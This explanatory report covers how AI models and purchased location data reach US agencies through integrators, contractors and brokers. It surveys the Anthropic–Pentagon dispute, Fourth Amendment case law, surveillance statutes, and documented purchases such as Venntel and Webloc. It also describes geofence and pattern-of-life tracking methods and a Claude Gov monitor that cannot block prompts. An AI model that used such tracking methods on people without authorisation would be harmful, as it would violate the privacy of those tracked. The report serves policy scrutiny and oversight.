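# Prohibited AI surveillance routed through contractors and data brokers: how it happens and what would stop it

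## The parties between a model provider and an agency

A model provider is a company that trains a large AI model and sets the terms on which others may use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American examples. Some providers forbid their customers to use their models for mass surveillance of people in the United States. A provider usually writes its prohibitions into a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that customers accept by contract. But the government agency that uses a model may not be the provider's customer. It may buy a finished system from another company that has built the model into it, or hire a contractor to do the analysis.

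An agency can also buy the information it analyzes. It often needs a warrant or other court approval to force a company to hand over records (compelled disclosure), but it can buy many of the same kinds of records without that approval. The US government calls data that anyone can buy "commercially available information". Much of it comes from data brokers, businesses that collect and sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with.

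An agency gets the model through one supply chain and records about people through another, and each chain includes several companies.

### From provider to agency

Claude, Anthropic's large language model, is the best-documented case of a commercial model reaching the Pentagon through other companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir Technologies, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. Under the arrangement Anthropic and Palantir announced, Anthropic supplied the model, Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud infrastructure and the managed service for running it, and Palantir built it into its AI Platform. Palantir hosted Claude in an environment with Impact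 Level 6 accreditation, the Pentagon's security grade for cloud systems that hold classified information up to Secret.

Palantir acts here as an integrator, a company that builds a provider's model into a system it sells to an agency. The government analyst works in Palantir's software, on whatever data the agency has loaded into it. The purposes the companies advertised included rapidly processing large amounts of complex data and identifying patterns and trends. Both descriptions apply equally to analyzing the movements of a foreign army and those of Americans.

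From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic restricted access to customers who work in classified environments (*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, 2025). In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. In government contracting, the company that holds the contract with the agency is the prime contractor, and its suppliers are subcontractors. Anthropic dealt with the Pentagon directly under the July agreement, while its model continued to reach classified networks inside Palantir's product.

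Anthropic could see or control very little of this, according to the facts listed as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its part in the deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or to a primary defense contractor. It cannot alter the deployed model, shut it down, or read users' prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The court called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit."

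Almost everything therefore depends on the contract terms and on which companies accepted them. By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, though it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court said the department's "platform partners" had agreed to this policy. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, similarly referred in a March 2026 memorandum to the terms of service in Anthropic's existing contract with "our Prime contractor."

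A contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. A provider that wants a restriction to reach the next buyer normally relies on a flow-down clause, which requires the buyer to impose the same restriction on its own customers or subcontractors. Anthropic's ban would need one such clause to pass from the integrator to the agency, and another to pass from the agency to an outside firm that the agency lets into the system. At every handover, the company that has to insist on the restriction could lose a sale by doing so.

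### From phone to agency

The other chain starts with an ordinary app. A phone's location can leave the app through a software development kit, a package of code that an outside company supplies and the app's developer builds in. It can also leave through real-time bidding, the near-instant automated auction in which companies bid for the space each time an app shows an advertisement. Surveillance firms, or advertising companies working on their behalf, can watch the auction and extract details of the phone, including its location, according to LWN's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, a digest of reporting by the news site 404 Media. Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, has bought location data from both sources, as described in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apps reveal your location to advertisers*.

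The steps between the auction and the agency are harder to observe. One of the fullest public accounts is the *Complaint* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, announced in December 2024 against the data broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel. A month later, the FTC (2025) finalized an order against the two companies over their tracking of people and their sale of sensitive location data. The details that follow are the FTC's allegations, not a court's findings, although many come from the companies' own documents.

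Gravy Analytics bought its phone location data from suppliers, which had obtained it from apps, the advertising marketplace or other suppliers. The company claimed to handle more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. Each signal consisted of a latitude, a longitude and a time, attached to a mobile advertising ID, the code that a phone's operating system assigns to the device for marketers to use. Gravy Analytics wanted coordinates to at least five decimal places, which locates a phone to within about a meter.

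Gravy Analytics sold data to businesses and passed it to Venntel for sale to the public sector. The FTC gave "government contractors" as an example of Venntel's customers, so the last buyer of the data can be a private firm working for an agency rather than the agency itself.

Venntel's customers could draw a boundary around a place and collect an identifier for every device that entered it, or follow a single device continuously. The company promoted the data as a way to learn a phone user's pattern of life, meaning the person's routines, places and contacts as reconstructed from records over time. In one demonstration, it tracked a device for 90 days and identified where its owner slept and worked and which other government buildings the owner visited. The records carried no names, but a phone that spends every night at one address is fairly easy to link to its owner. At least one of Gravy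 Analytics' suppliers also advertised a service that matched advertising IDs to names, addresses and phone numbers.

The phone's owner had received a kind of promise on the screen that asked for permission. One example in the complaint opened with "Let's get you some cash" and invited the user to share a location to see nearby stores and offers, but did not mention data brokers or the government. Venntel had no process for checking whether people had agreed to government use, and relied on Gravy Analytics to check. Gravy Analytics sent questionnaires to its suppliers but kept buying from some that gave vague answers or none. Flow-down clauses can fail in the same way if each company accepts an assurance from the next one in the chain and nobody checks what happened at the other end.

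### Where the chains meet

The data and model supply chains meet wherever someone loads purchased records into a system that contains a model, whether on an agency's network or a contractor's. In a brief supporting Anthropic, attached to ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the two civil liberties groups described the Pentagon's handling of purchased data. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for instance, has kept the US phone locations it buys in a dedicated database, which its staff may search with internal approval alone. The groups argued that AI tools can combine such datasets, map people's contacts and build dossiers far faster than human analysts. The brief is advocacy, but it draws partly on government material, including a 2022 report by advisers to the Director of National Intelligence. The advisers observed that the government could never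 have compelled billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones and connected cars have had this effect anyway.

None of this establishes that anyone has used Claude on purchased records about Americans. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not find out from its own systems.

An "any lawful use" contract term lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, whatever the provider's usage policy says. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to put the term into every contract through which it procures AI services. Few laws limit what the government may do with commercially available data, as Axios pointed out in *AI's mass surveillance problem*. A provider that accepts the term without exceptions therefore gives up most of its say over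 whether its model is used to analyze purchased records.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating over such a term since the fall of 2025, when they began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department wanted "all lawful uses" for itself, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. Its chief executive publicly refused on February 26. Talks continued until the deadline, and by most accounts they failed over purchased data. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarizes reports by The New York Times and The Atlantic based on anonymous sources, Michael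 pressed for permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data on Americans, including locations and browsing histories. The Atlantic also listed credit card transactions and the questions people put to chatbots. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs surveillance for foreign intelligence. In return it wanted a binding guarantee that commercial data on Americans would be off limits, which the Pentagon refused to give. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have since divided over that decision. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld Claude's exclusion from the department's systems.

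Anthropic's offer suggests that it saw more danger in purchased data than in material gathered under the surveillance statute. That material can be extremely sensitive, but Congress has set rules for how agencies collect and handle it, and far fewer rules apply to purchased data. The Pentagon's demand expressly covered contractors and subcontractors, so it would have passed a permission down the same chain that a flow-down clause uses to pass down a restriction.

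The Pentagon and Anthropic sounded closer in public than they were. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal," as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that some such surveillance may be legal today because the law has not caught up with what AI can do. He gave the purchase of Americans' movement and browsing records as an example. If mass surveillance is illegal by definition, a lawful analysis of purchased records does not count as mass surveillance, however many people it covers. An official could then order that analysis after promising in good faith never to conduct mass surveillance.

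People outside the two organizations also disagreed. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the Pentagon could reasonably want full control of its tools within the law, though he also thought the lack of clear rules had bred distrust. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, attributed the dispute more to personalities and politics than to policy. The Spokesman-Review reported that Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote to Amodei and three rival chief executives to ask whether their companies prohibit government customers from using their products to analyze commercial data such as location and web browsing.

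### Whose promise

Wyden asked about government customers, but an agency can get the results of surveillance without buying the data or the AI itself. For example, a contractor could buy a location feed from a reseller, run it through a model licensed from an integrator, and sell the agency a report listing the people who regularly visit a certain mosque, with their home addresses.

The app's developer told phone owners that their location would help them find shops, but that assurance was worthless well before the contractor bought the data. The integrator accepted the provider's usage policy, but the contractor did the analysis, and whether the contractor broke a promise depends on whether the integrator's terms included the provider's ban. The agency may have promised the provider nothing, or only that it would stay within the law. The provider has told the public that it forbids this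 use of its model, but it cannot see that the use took place.

Anyone drafting or judging such a ban needs to be able to say which of these promises the contractor's report breaks, who made that promise, and to whom. If the ban covers only what a direct customer does, or if "surveillance" means only collecting data and not analyzing data someone has already bought, nobody may have broken any promise to the provider.

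## What US law permits when an agency buys data

An "any lawful use" term permits whatever the law doesn't forbid, and the law forbids fairly little when an agency buys data. When agencies buy data that they would need a warrant to demand, they rely on an unsettled reading of the Constitution and on a gap in a 1986 statute, which covers phone companies but not data brokers. Beyond that, agencies mostly follow rules that the executive branch has written for itself.

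### From bank records to phone locations

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court's newest ruling on phone data, Justice Elena Kagan traced the cases that determine when the government needs a warrant. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a wiretap case, officials have conducted a "search" if they intrude on something that a person reasonably expects to keep private. They generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge may issue one only on probable cause and only for a specifically described search. If their conduct is not a search, the amendment's warrant rule does not apply.

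For a long time, the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement did not cover business records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the checks and deposit slips he had given his bank, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass the information on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Lawyers call the result the third-party doctrine. Where it applies, the Fourth Amendment does not require a warrant, whether the government demands the records or buys them.

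*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) created the difference. Police investigating robberies had ordered a wireless carrier to hand over seven days of records of the cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. The records located him about 101 times a day, but only to within a sector of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court nevertheless held that obtaining them was a search. People carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, and the records let police reconstruct anyone's movements without having chosen a suspect beforehand. The Court also thought that people do not really choose to share this information, because they can hardly take part in modern life without a phone. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in place and did not decide whether police could obtain less than seven days of records without a warrant.

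*Chatrie* answered that question. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to produce data on phones that had been near the building. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google first gave the police anonymous records for 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period. The police narrowed the list to nine, received two hours of movements for each of them, and finally asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

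On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Kagan, writing for five of them, rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count, because even a short record can show that someone visited a psychiatrist or attended a political rally. A two-hour limit also does little to restrict police who can choose any two hours from a complete log. The government also argued that Chatrie had volunteered the data by switching the service on. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly pressed its users to do so, and that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves some kind of opt-in.

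The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and it limited its holding to phone locations. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments can be about as revealing, yet the majority had, at least ostensibly, left them under the third-party doctrine. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* raised similar questions about license plate readers, drones and facial recognition.

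This makes it awkward to base a ban on "data that would otherwise require a warrant." Of the commercial data that the Pentagon reportedly wanted to analyze, phone locations now have clear constitutional protection against a government demand. Card transactions have almost none while *Miller* stands, and protection for browsing histories and questions to chatbots is uncertain.

### The compelled-disclosure argument

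In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police used legal orders to make a company produce records. Neither majority had to decide what rule applies when a company sells them voluntarily, and none of the opinions in *Chatrie* discusses government purchases.

Agencies have relied on that gap for years. In a January 2021 memorandum, which the ACLU and CDT cite in their brief, the Defense Intelligence Agency called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that did not address purchases or national security techniques. A senior Pentagon official took a similar position in a December 2023 letter to Senator Wyden. Both documents predate *Chatrie*, but a few weeks after that ruling, Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* still described the government as applying the warrant requirement only to compelled production.

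The reasoning is roughly that a warrant protects people when the state uses its power to take something its holder would otherwise keep. A broker sells its data willingly, and the agency uses no power that a private customer lacks. On this view, the purchase is not a search, even if police would need a warrant to demand the same records.

The 2022 report by advisers to the Director of National Intelligence offered several versions of this argument, according to the ACLU and CDT. Some purchases may have features that take them outside *Carpenter*. Intelligence work may also count as a "special need", the label courts use when they excuse the government from getting a warrant because its purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement. The seller may also be able to consent on its own, at least if the person whose data it is selling is not "present" and objecting. This resembles the rule for shared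 homes, where one occupant can often let the police in while another is out.

Both sides can find support in the wording of *Chatrie*. Near the start, Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location records, which favors the agencies. Elsewhere she used "acquire" and "access", and either word would cover a purchase. She also denied that people who use their phones in ordinary ways share information "which then can be freely passed on to the government". That wording largely fits the broker trade, but the case did not involve a sale, so a later court could treat it as a passing remark.

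A court would also have to compare the data. Gravy Analytics' own figures work out to roughly 17 signals a day per device, against about 720 for Location History, but its coordinates were much more precise than Google's. Google's users could review and edit their Location History like a journal, which helped persuade the Court that the records were in some sense theirs. Few people have seen a broker's file on them, but few customers had seen their carrier's cell-site records either, and *Carpenter* protected those. These differences do not seem large enough to take brokers' location data outside the two rulings.

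After *Chatrie*, agencies can no longer argue with much confidence that people lose their privacy interest in phone locations simply because a company holds them. Their main remaining argument is that the seller provides the data willingly. NACDL, the national association of criminal defense lawyers, told its members only that the ruling could help limit access to equivalent information from brokers. That caution seems right, and a provider should not assume that the courts have already barred these purchases.

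### A statute that stops at the first company

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers providers of "electronic communication services", such as phone and email companies, and providers of "remote computing services", which are companies that store or process data for the public. The government must use a warrant, court order or subpoena, depending on the data, to obtain records from either kind of provider. Neither may voluntarily give customer records to a government body, except in emergencies and a few other situations.

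The Act lets a provider disclose customer records, though not the contents of messages, to anyone other than a government body. It would therefore let a carrier sell a marketing firm the customer records that the carrier could not sell to the FBI. It would also let the marketing firm sell those records to the FBI, because the restriction applies only to companies that provide one of the covered services.

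Much of the data in the broker market comes straight from apps without passing through a covered company. The ACLU and CDT point out that many US privacy laws were written before the public internet or this kind of data trade existed.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has a comparable gap. It regulates several kinds of surveillance and physical search but does not explicitly address purchases from brokers, and the Pentagon maintains that it does not cover them. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of virtually every phone call to, from or within the United States, on the theory that all of them were "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. In 2015, the USA FREEDOM Act banned domestic bulk collection under FISA. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, argues that purchases now undermine the ban.

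This is hard to dispute as a description of the result. The phone program involved a single type of record, while the government now buys locations, browsing histories, financial transactions and more, according to Just Security. The legal argument is weaker, because Congress restricted what agencies could collect under the surveillance statute, and an agency does not need that statute to buy data.

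### Rules the executive branch writes for itself

Intelligence agencies work mainly under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, and under procedures that implement it. These allow the Defense Department to conduct a broad range of foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, including collecting information about foreign governments, organizations and people.

Under DoD Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016, the department's staff may intentionally collect publicly available information about US persons (chiefly citizens and lawful permanent residents, wherever they are). They need only reasonably believe that the information is necessary for one of the department's functions. "Publicly available" includes anything "available to the public by subscription or purchase", so a record of where someone sleeps can qualify if it is for sale to the public.

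Even that mild condition may not apply when an agency buys a worldwide dataset to look for foreigners. The ACLU and CDT suggest that the agency may not regard the Americans' records in it as "intentionally" collected. The Defense Intelligence Agency, however, knows that the data it buys includes US locations, because it sorts them into a separate database.

In May 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a framework on commercially available information for all intelligence agencies. It adds protections for "sensitive" data, and each agency decides which of its datasets qualify. According to Just Security, agencies consider whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personally identifiable information, and whether it contains more than a "de minimis" volume of information about Americans' activities that establishes a pattern of life over an extended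 period.

The framework does not list location data as sensitive, and it leaves each agency to decide what "substantial volume" and "pattern of life" mean. It lists useful controls, such as restricting access, requiring written justification and deleting information about US persons, but agencies choose which to apply. Agencies must also limit their collection of sensitive personal information "to the maximum extent feasible", but only as far as their mission or administrative needs allow.

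Suppose an agency buys two hours of location signals from 5,000 phones at a demonstration. Two hours is not an extended period, so the pattern-of-life test probably would not apply. The other test might apply, but the records contain advertising IDs and no names, so the agency would have to decide whether those IDs identify people and whether 5,000 of them is a substantial volume. Under *Chatrie*, the agency would ordinarily need a warrant to demand the same data from a company like Google.

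The office amended the framework in February 2025, more than a year before that ruling. AI Analytics' *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* lists the change as a technical amendment. The policy it describes replaces the May 2024 version and sets requirements for assessment, approval, safeguards and reporting.

Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, wrote that the office released its first report on commercial data in September 2026. The short report gave new figures on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy, and disclosed some of their uses and spending. Sherman thought it had widened the transparency gap between the intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement agencies, and urged Congress to make the latter disclose what they buy too.

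Separate rules govern the use of AI. In 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI and an accompanying framework, which covered the use of AI on all national security data, including purchased data. Just Security called this an important step but said it left agencies too much discretion and relied almost entirely on internal oversight. On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded both documents and replaced them with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11.

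The new memorandum requires agencies to use AI consistently with civil liberties, the Constitution and privacy law, but gives no details on how to do so. Where the law already permits an agency to buy and analyze a dataset, a general duty to obey the law adds very little protection. The administration planned to issue a more detailed framework on governance and safeguards in September 2026. Anyone negotiating an "any lawful use" term should check whether that framework is in force and mentions purchased data, because an agency's lawyers may cite it as the safeguard that makes a provider's ban unnecessary.

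### When a contractor counts as the government

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, but an agency cannot escape it by hiring someone else to conduct a search. Under *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the amendment applies to a private party that acts as an "instrument or agent" of the government. In that case, federal rules permitted but did not require railroads to give workers some drug and alcohol tests. The Court still treated these tests as government searches because officials had removed the legal obstacles, encouraged the testing and wanted a share of the results. Courts look at how deeply the government was involved, with no fixed threshold.

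If an agency hires a contractor to find out who regularly visits a certain mosque, the contractor would very probably count as the agency's agent. An app developer that collected location data for advertising before any agency showed an interest probably would not. A broker that changes what it collects to suit its government customers is a harder case.

Whether a contractor is the government's agent determines only whether its actions count as the government's. If buying data is not a search when the government does it, it is not a search when a contractor does it on the government's behalf. The contractor's status matters if analyzing purchased records can itself be a search.

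Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate opinion in *Chatrie*, which no other justice joined, gives that idea some support. Gorsuch would drop the expectation-of-privacy test and ask whether the government looked through a person's "papers" or "effects" to find something. He concluded that Location History was Chatrie's property. Under Google's terms, it was the user's information, Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and Google promised to protect it from unauthorized disclosure. Several states also treat computer data as property. On this view, running a query on a purchased file could be a search if the phone's owner still has property rights in the file. Owners may have trouble proving those rights, since an app's terms may allow the developer to pass the data on.

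The Privacy Act of 1974 can also apply to records systems that contractors run. The Act limits how federal agencies keep and share records about citizens and lawful permanent residents. When an agency hires a company to operate a "system of records" on its behalf to carry out an agency function, the agency must apply the Act's requirements to that system. A system of records is a group of records under an agency's control from which the agency retrieves information by a person's name or another identifier assigned to the person.

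A contractor that maintains an agency's files on named people is therefore covered, but a broker that sells an agency a subscription to its own commercial database generally is not. The definition can also exclude a database on the agency's own servers if staff search it by place and time and never by person. Whether an advertising ID counts as a personal identifier is debatable, because it belongs to a device rather than a person.

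The Act would matter in the mosque example because it bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, including religious worship, unless a statute or the person concerned expressly authorizes it. An exception covers records that are pertinent to, and within the scope of, an authorized law enforcement activity. The same restriction applies to the contractor's database if it is a system of records operated for the agency. If the contractor searches its own commercial database and delivers only a report, the agency may still have to follow the Act when it files the report, but the Act might not cover the database.

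### The case for buying, and the replies

One argument for letting agencies buy location data is that advertisers, investors, and foreign intelligence services working through front companies can buy it, so it would be strange to bar only the US government. The Supreme Court has sometimes reasoned similarly. It allowed police to search garbage left at the curb and to observe a backyard from an aircraft, partly because any member of the public could have done the same.

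Defenders can add that the company, not the customer, owns its business records. In *Chatrie*, Alito imagined a travel agency that keeps a detailed record of a client's trips, under a contract that lets it use the information for its own purposes. He argued that under the older understanding of the Fourth Amendment, the client could not object if a grand jury demanded those records. It is hard to see why the client should have a stronger objection if the travel agency sold them. Alito also thought that legislatures should be mainly responsible for regulating new methods of investigation, and Congress has so far left most purchases legal.

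Counterintelligence provides perhaps the most practical argument. Officers looking for a foreign spy often do not know whom to suspect, so they cannot show probable cause about a particular person. Location data might show that the same phone keeps appearing near a military base and a foreign diplomat's home. An agency can also buy data to find out what a hostile service could learn about the agency's staff. This is worth knowing because Venntel was able to track a visitor to government buildings.

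Critics first question whether the seller's consent is enough. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* recounts an analogy by Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, in which police who want to search a home without a warrant pay the landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key. Laperruque argued that nobody would think this constitutional, even though the landlord was willing. The analogy is apt because courts generally let someone who shares a home consent to a search of it but do not let a landlord consent for a tenant. A broker has more right to use its data than a landlord has to use a tenant's letters, but the people in the data never agreed to share their lives with the broker, and most have never heard of it.

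A search also does not require compulsion. The Supreme Court has found searches where police listened in on a phone call, pointed a thermal imager at a house and attached a GPS tracker to a car, all without forcing anyone to hand anything over. It also found searches in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, where a phone carrier and Google had already gathered the data. Those two cases count against a possible defense of purchasing, which is that police did the spying themselves in the first three cases, whereas a broker has already gathered its data by the time an agency calls.

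The comparison with garbage fails too, because people who leave a bag at the curb know that others can open it, whereas people who share their location to get shopping offers may not know that anyone will sell it. Venntel's public-sector business was also not really a market open to anyone.

The special needs doctrine can excuse the lack of a warrant, but the search must still be reasonable. In *Skinner*, the Court held that the drug tests were searches and then upheld them because of the dangers of impaired railroad workers. An agency that defended its purchases this way would invite judges to examine how much data it bought, how long it kept the data and who could search it.

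Counterintelligence is a good reason for some purchases, but officials can define it too broadly. According to Just Security, an Army intelligence program during the Vietnam War monitored civil rights and antiwar groups, used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. The Trump administration has designated various foreign groups as terrorist organizations, and Americans with slight connections to those groups could be subjected to methods meant for foreign intelligence. The search for a spy near a military base would justify an exception with defined purposes and outside approval, but not a standing right to buy everyone's location data.

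The critics have the better argument about phone locations. Their constitutional case is much weaker for bank and purchase records, which the Fourth Amendment still allows the government to demand without a warrant, so they need Congress to protect those records.

The courts may take a long time to settle even the question of phone locations. ACLU and CDT describe how the government keeps surveillance programs classified and often fails to notify the people it has watched, including defendants. Investigators sometimes use "parallel construction", recreating the trail of evidence from another source to hide the original. When people sue, the government argues that they cannot show they were surveilled, and then that the case would expose state secrets. A defendant who proves that a search was unlawful may still fail to keep the evidence out of court. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that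 the geofence warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. An agency that uses purchased data only for intelligence, and never at trial, does not risk having a court exclude it.

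## Documented government purchases of data on Americans

Agencies seldom have to defend their purchases in court, so most of what the public knows about them comes from journalists, records requests and members of Congress, especially Senator Wyden. These accounts usually establish which agency had the data, but they identify the seller less often and rarely give a price.

### Military and intelligence agencies

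In 2020, the technology news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Users have a good reason to share their location with such an app, because prayer times and the direction of Mecca depend on it. The purchase also covered other consumer apps with millions of American users, according to Just Security. Somebody had presumably combined the data from these unrelated apps before the command got access.

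The download figure is worldwide, so it is a poor guide to how many Americans were in the data. But the app's name alone strongly suggests a user's religion, even without location data. The Pentagon has acknowledged buying commercial data, but it has not revealed how much and has justified the purchases only in very general terms.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote in its January 2021 memorandum that it was funding another agency's purchase of smartphone location data, according to AI Analytics' *SpyLedger procurement and oversight*, an index of government records. The data covered the whole world. The DIA did not name the purchasing agency or the vendor, or give the price. A search for location-data contracts under the DIA's name could easily have found nothing.

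The agency wrote the memorandum to clarify a briefing it had given the previous month. The New York Times reported on the purchases in 2021. The agency's legal theory was the narrow reading of *Carpenter* described above. The memorandum does not establish whether the arrangement still exists.

Private contractors can conceal a buyer in much the same way. The Wall Street Journal investigated Near Intelligence, which bought personal data from brokers that usually sold to advertisers. According to Ankney's summary of the investigation in *Data Mining*, Near sold the data to government contractors, which passed it to federal military and intelligence agencies. The data therefore went through at least three companies after leaving the app or advertising network: a broker, Near and a contractor. Near claimed to have data on more than a billion phones and other devices, but that figure doesn't show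 how many of the devices belonged to Americans or how much of the data any agency searched.

Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of global internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. According to Just Security, the records sometimes include people's browsing histories and the contents of their communications.

In a letter to Wyden dated December 11, 2023, and made public the following month, the National Security Agency (NSA) acknowledged a narrower purchase, of "netflow" records. These describe connections between computers, typically the addresses at each end, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. Some of the records concerned communications entirely within the United States. The letter did not include the vendor, price or volume. It does not prove that the NSA buys messages or complete browsing histories,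 although a record that someone's home connection reached a clinic's website could still be revealing.

The NSA also denied buying and using location data from phones "known to be" in use in the United States, or from vehicles known to be there. The denial does not cover phones whose location the agency has not established, and AI Analytics cautions against applying it to every way the NSA might obtain such data.

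The Pentagon's position, according to Just Security, is that its large warrantless purchases do not count as mass domestic surveillance.

### Homeland Security's phone tracking

Three agencies in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) bought phone-location data: Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service. The data came from apps and advertising companies. Venntel was one of the sellers.

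Government records described by the ACLU partly show how the agencies used the data, or thought they could. ICE had a document in which Venntel described tracing a single device through several places in the United States and Mexico. CBP tracked phones to "locations of law enforcement interest" and monitored "travel patterns". Secret Service staff discussed by email how investigators could find phones that had been near popular border crossings and then look up where those phones had been in the preceding months. This reverses the usual order of an investigation by starting with a place and using it to find suspects.

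CBP described its program as an evaluation, but it ran for almost five years, from December 2018 to September 19, 2023. According to internal privacy records reported by Biometric Update, CBP tested whether it could reconstruct people's movements across the country from the advertising IDs that apps collect and brokers sell. Documents published in 2026 show that some of the data came from advertising auctions.

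Nine days after it ended, the department's inspector general signed a report on all three agencies. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2023) found that they had broken the department's privacy rules and the E-Government Act of 2002. The act requires an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it buys certain sensitive technology or data. The assessment explains what personal information the agency will collect and how it will protect that information. The three agencies had also bought and used the data without first developing sufficient policies. They lacked internal controls too, according to *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections* (Villegas Bravo, 2024), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group.

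The inspector general found the purchases illegal, as some accounts say, because the agencies had violated a procedural statute. An agency that completed the assessment first could have bought the same data without breaking that requirement. The finding therefore supports the claim that the agencies ignored their own safeguards, but it does not settle whether the purchases were constitutional.

The inspector general recommended that the agencies stop using the data until they had approved assessments. The federal website that tracks these recommendations now lists that one as closed, but gives no date or reason. The inspector general also recommended a department-wide policy on commercial phone data. The website still listed that recommendation as open on September 9, 2026, almost three years after the report.

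In a privacy assessment published in August 2024, after the evaluation was over, CBP wrote that it had stopped collecting new data from vendors and would need a new assessment before starting again, but was still using the data it had kept. So after an agency stops buying data, a model could still analyze years of Americans' movements from its old files.

### ICE, ATF and a product called Webloc

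The Nebraska company Penlink sells Webloc, software that lets investigators search for phones that were in a chosen place during a chosen period. The data comes from consumer apps and advertising networks, according to *ATF stops using controversial Webloc phone tracking tool after scrutiny* (Tau and Durkin Richer, Associated Press, 2026).

Another firm, Cobwebs Technologies, developed Webloc. Meta banned Cobwebs in 2021 after finding that its customers were targeting activists, opposition politicians and officials in Hong Kong and Mexico. In 2023, a $200 million private equity deal combined the firm with Penlink, according to a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office.

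On September 16, 2025, ICE signed a purchase order with Penlink. The federal spending record describes licenses for products called Cobweb and Tangles, to gather open-source information in criminal investigations. By September 2026, ICE had committed $2,284,750 to the order. The record does not mention Webloc, but in the letter, a group of lawmakers led by Wyden cited press reports that ICE's no-bid contract with Penlink in 2025 had included Webloc licenses. If those reports are about the same order, the public description left out its most sensitive component. The spending record does not show whether they are, or how much of the money went to any one product.

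In a letter sent on March 3, 2026, the lawmakers asked the DHS inspector general for a second investigation, this time into whether ICE had resumed buying Americans' phone locations. Wyden's staff had asked ICE for a briefing in October 2025, soon after news of the contract broke, and in December they and ICE scheduled it for February. In the letter, as reproduced by Common Dreams, the lawmakers accused ICE of stonewalling congressional oversight.

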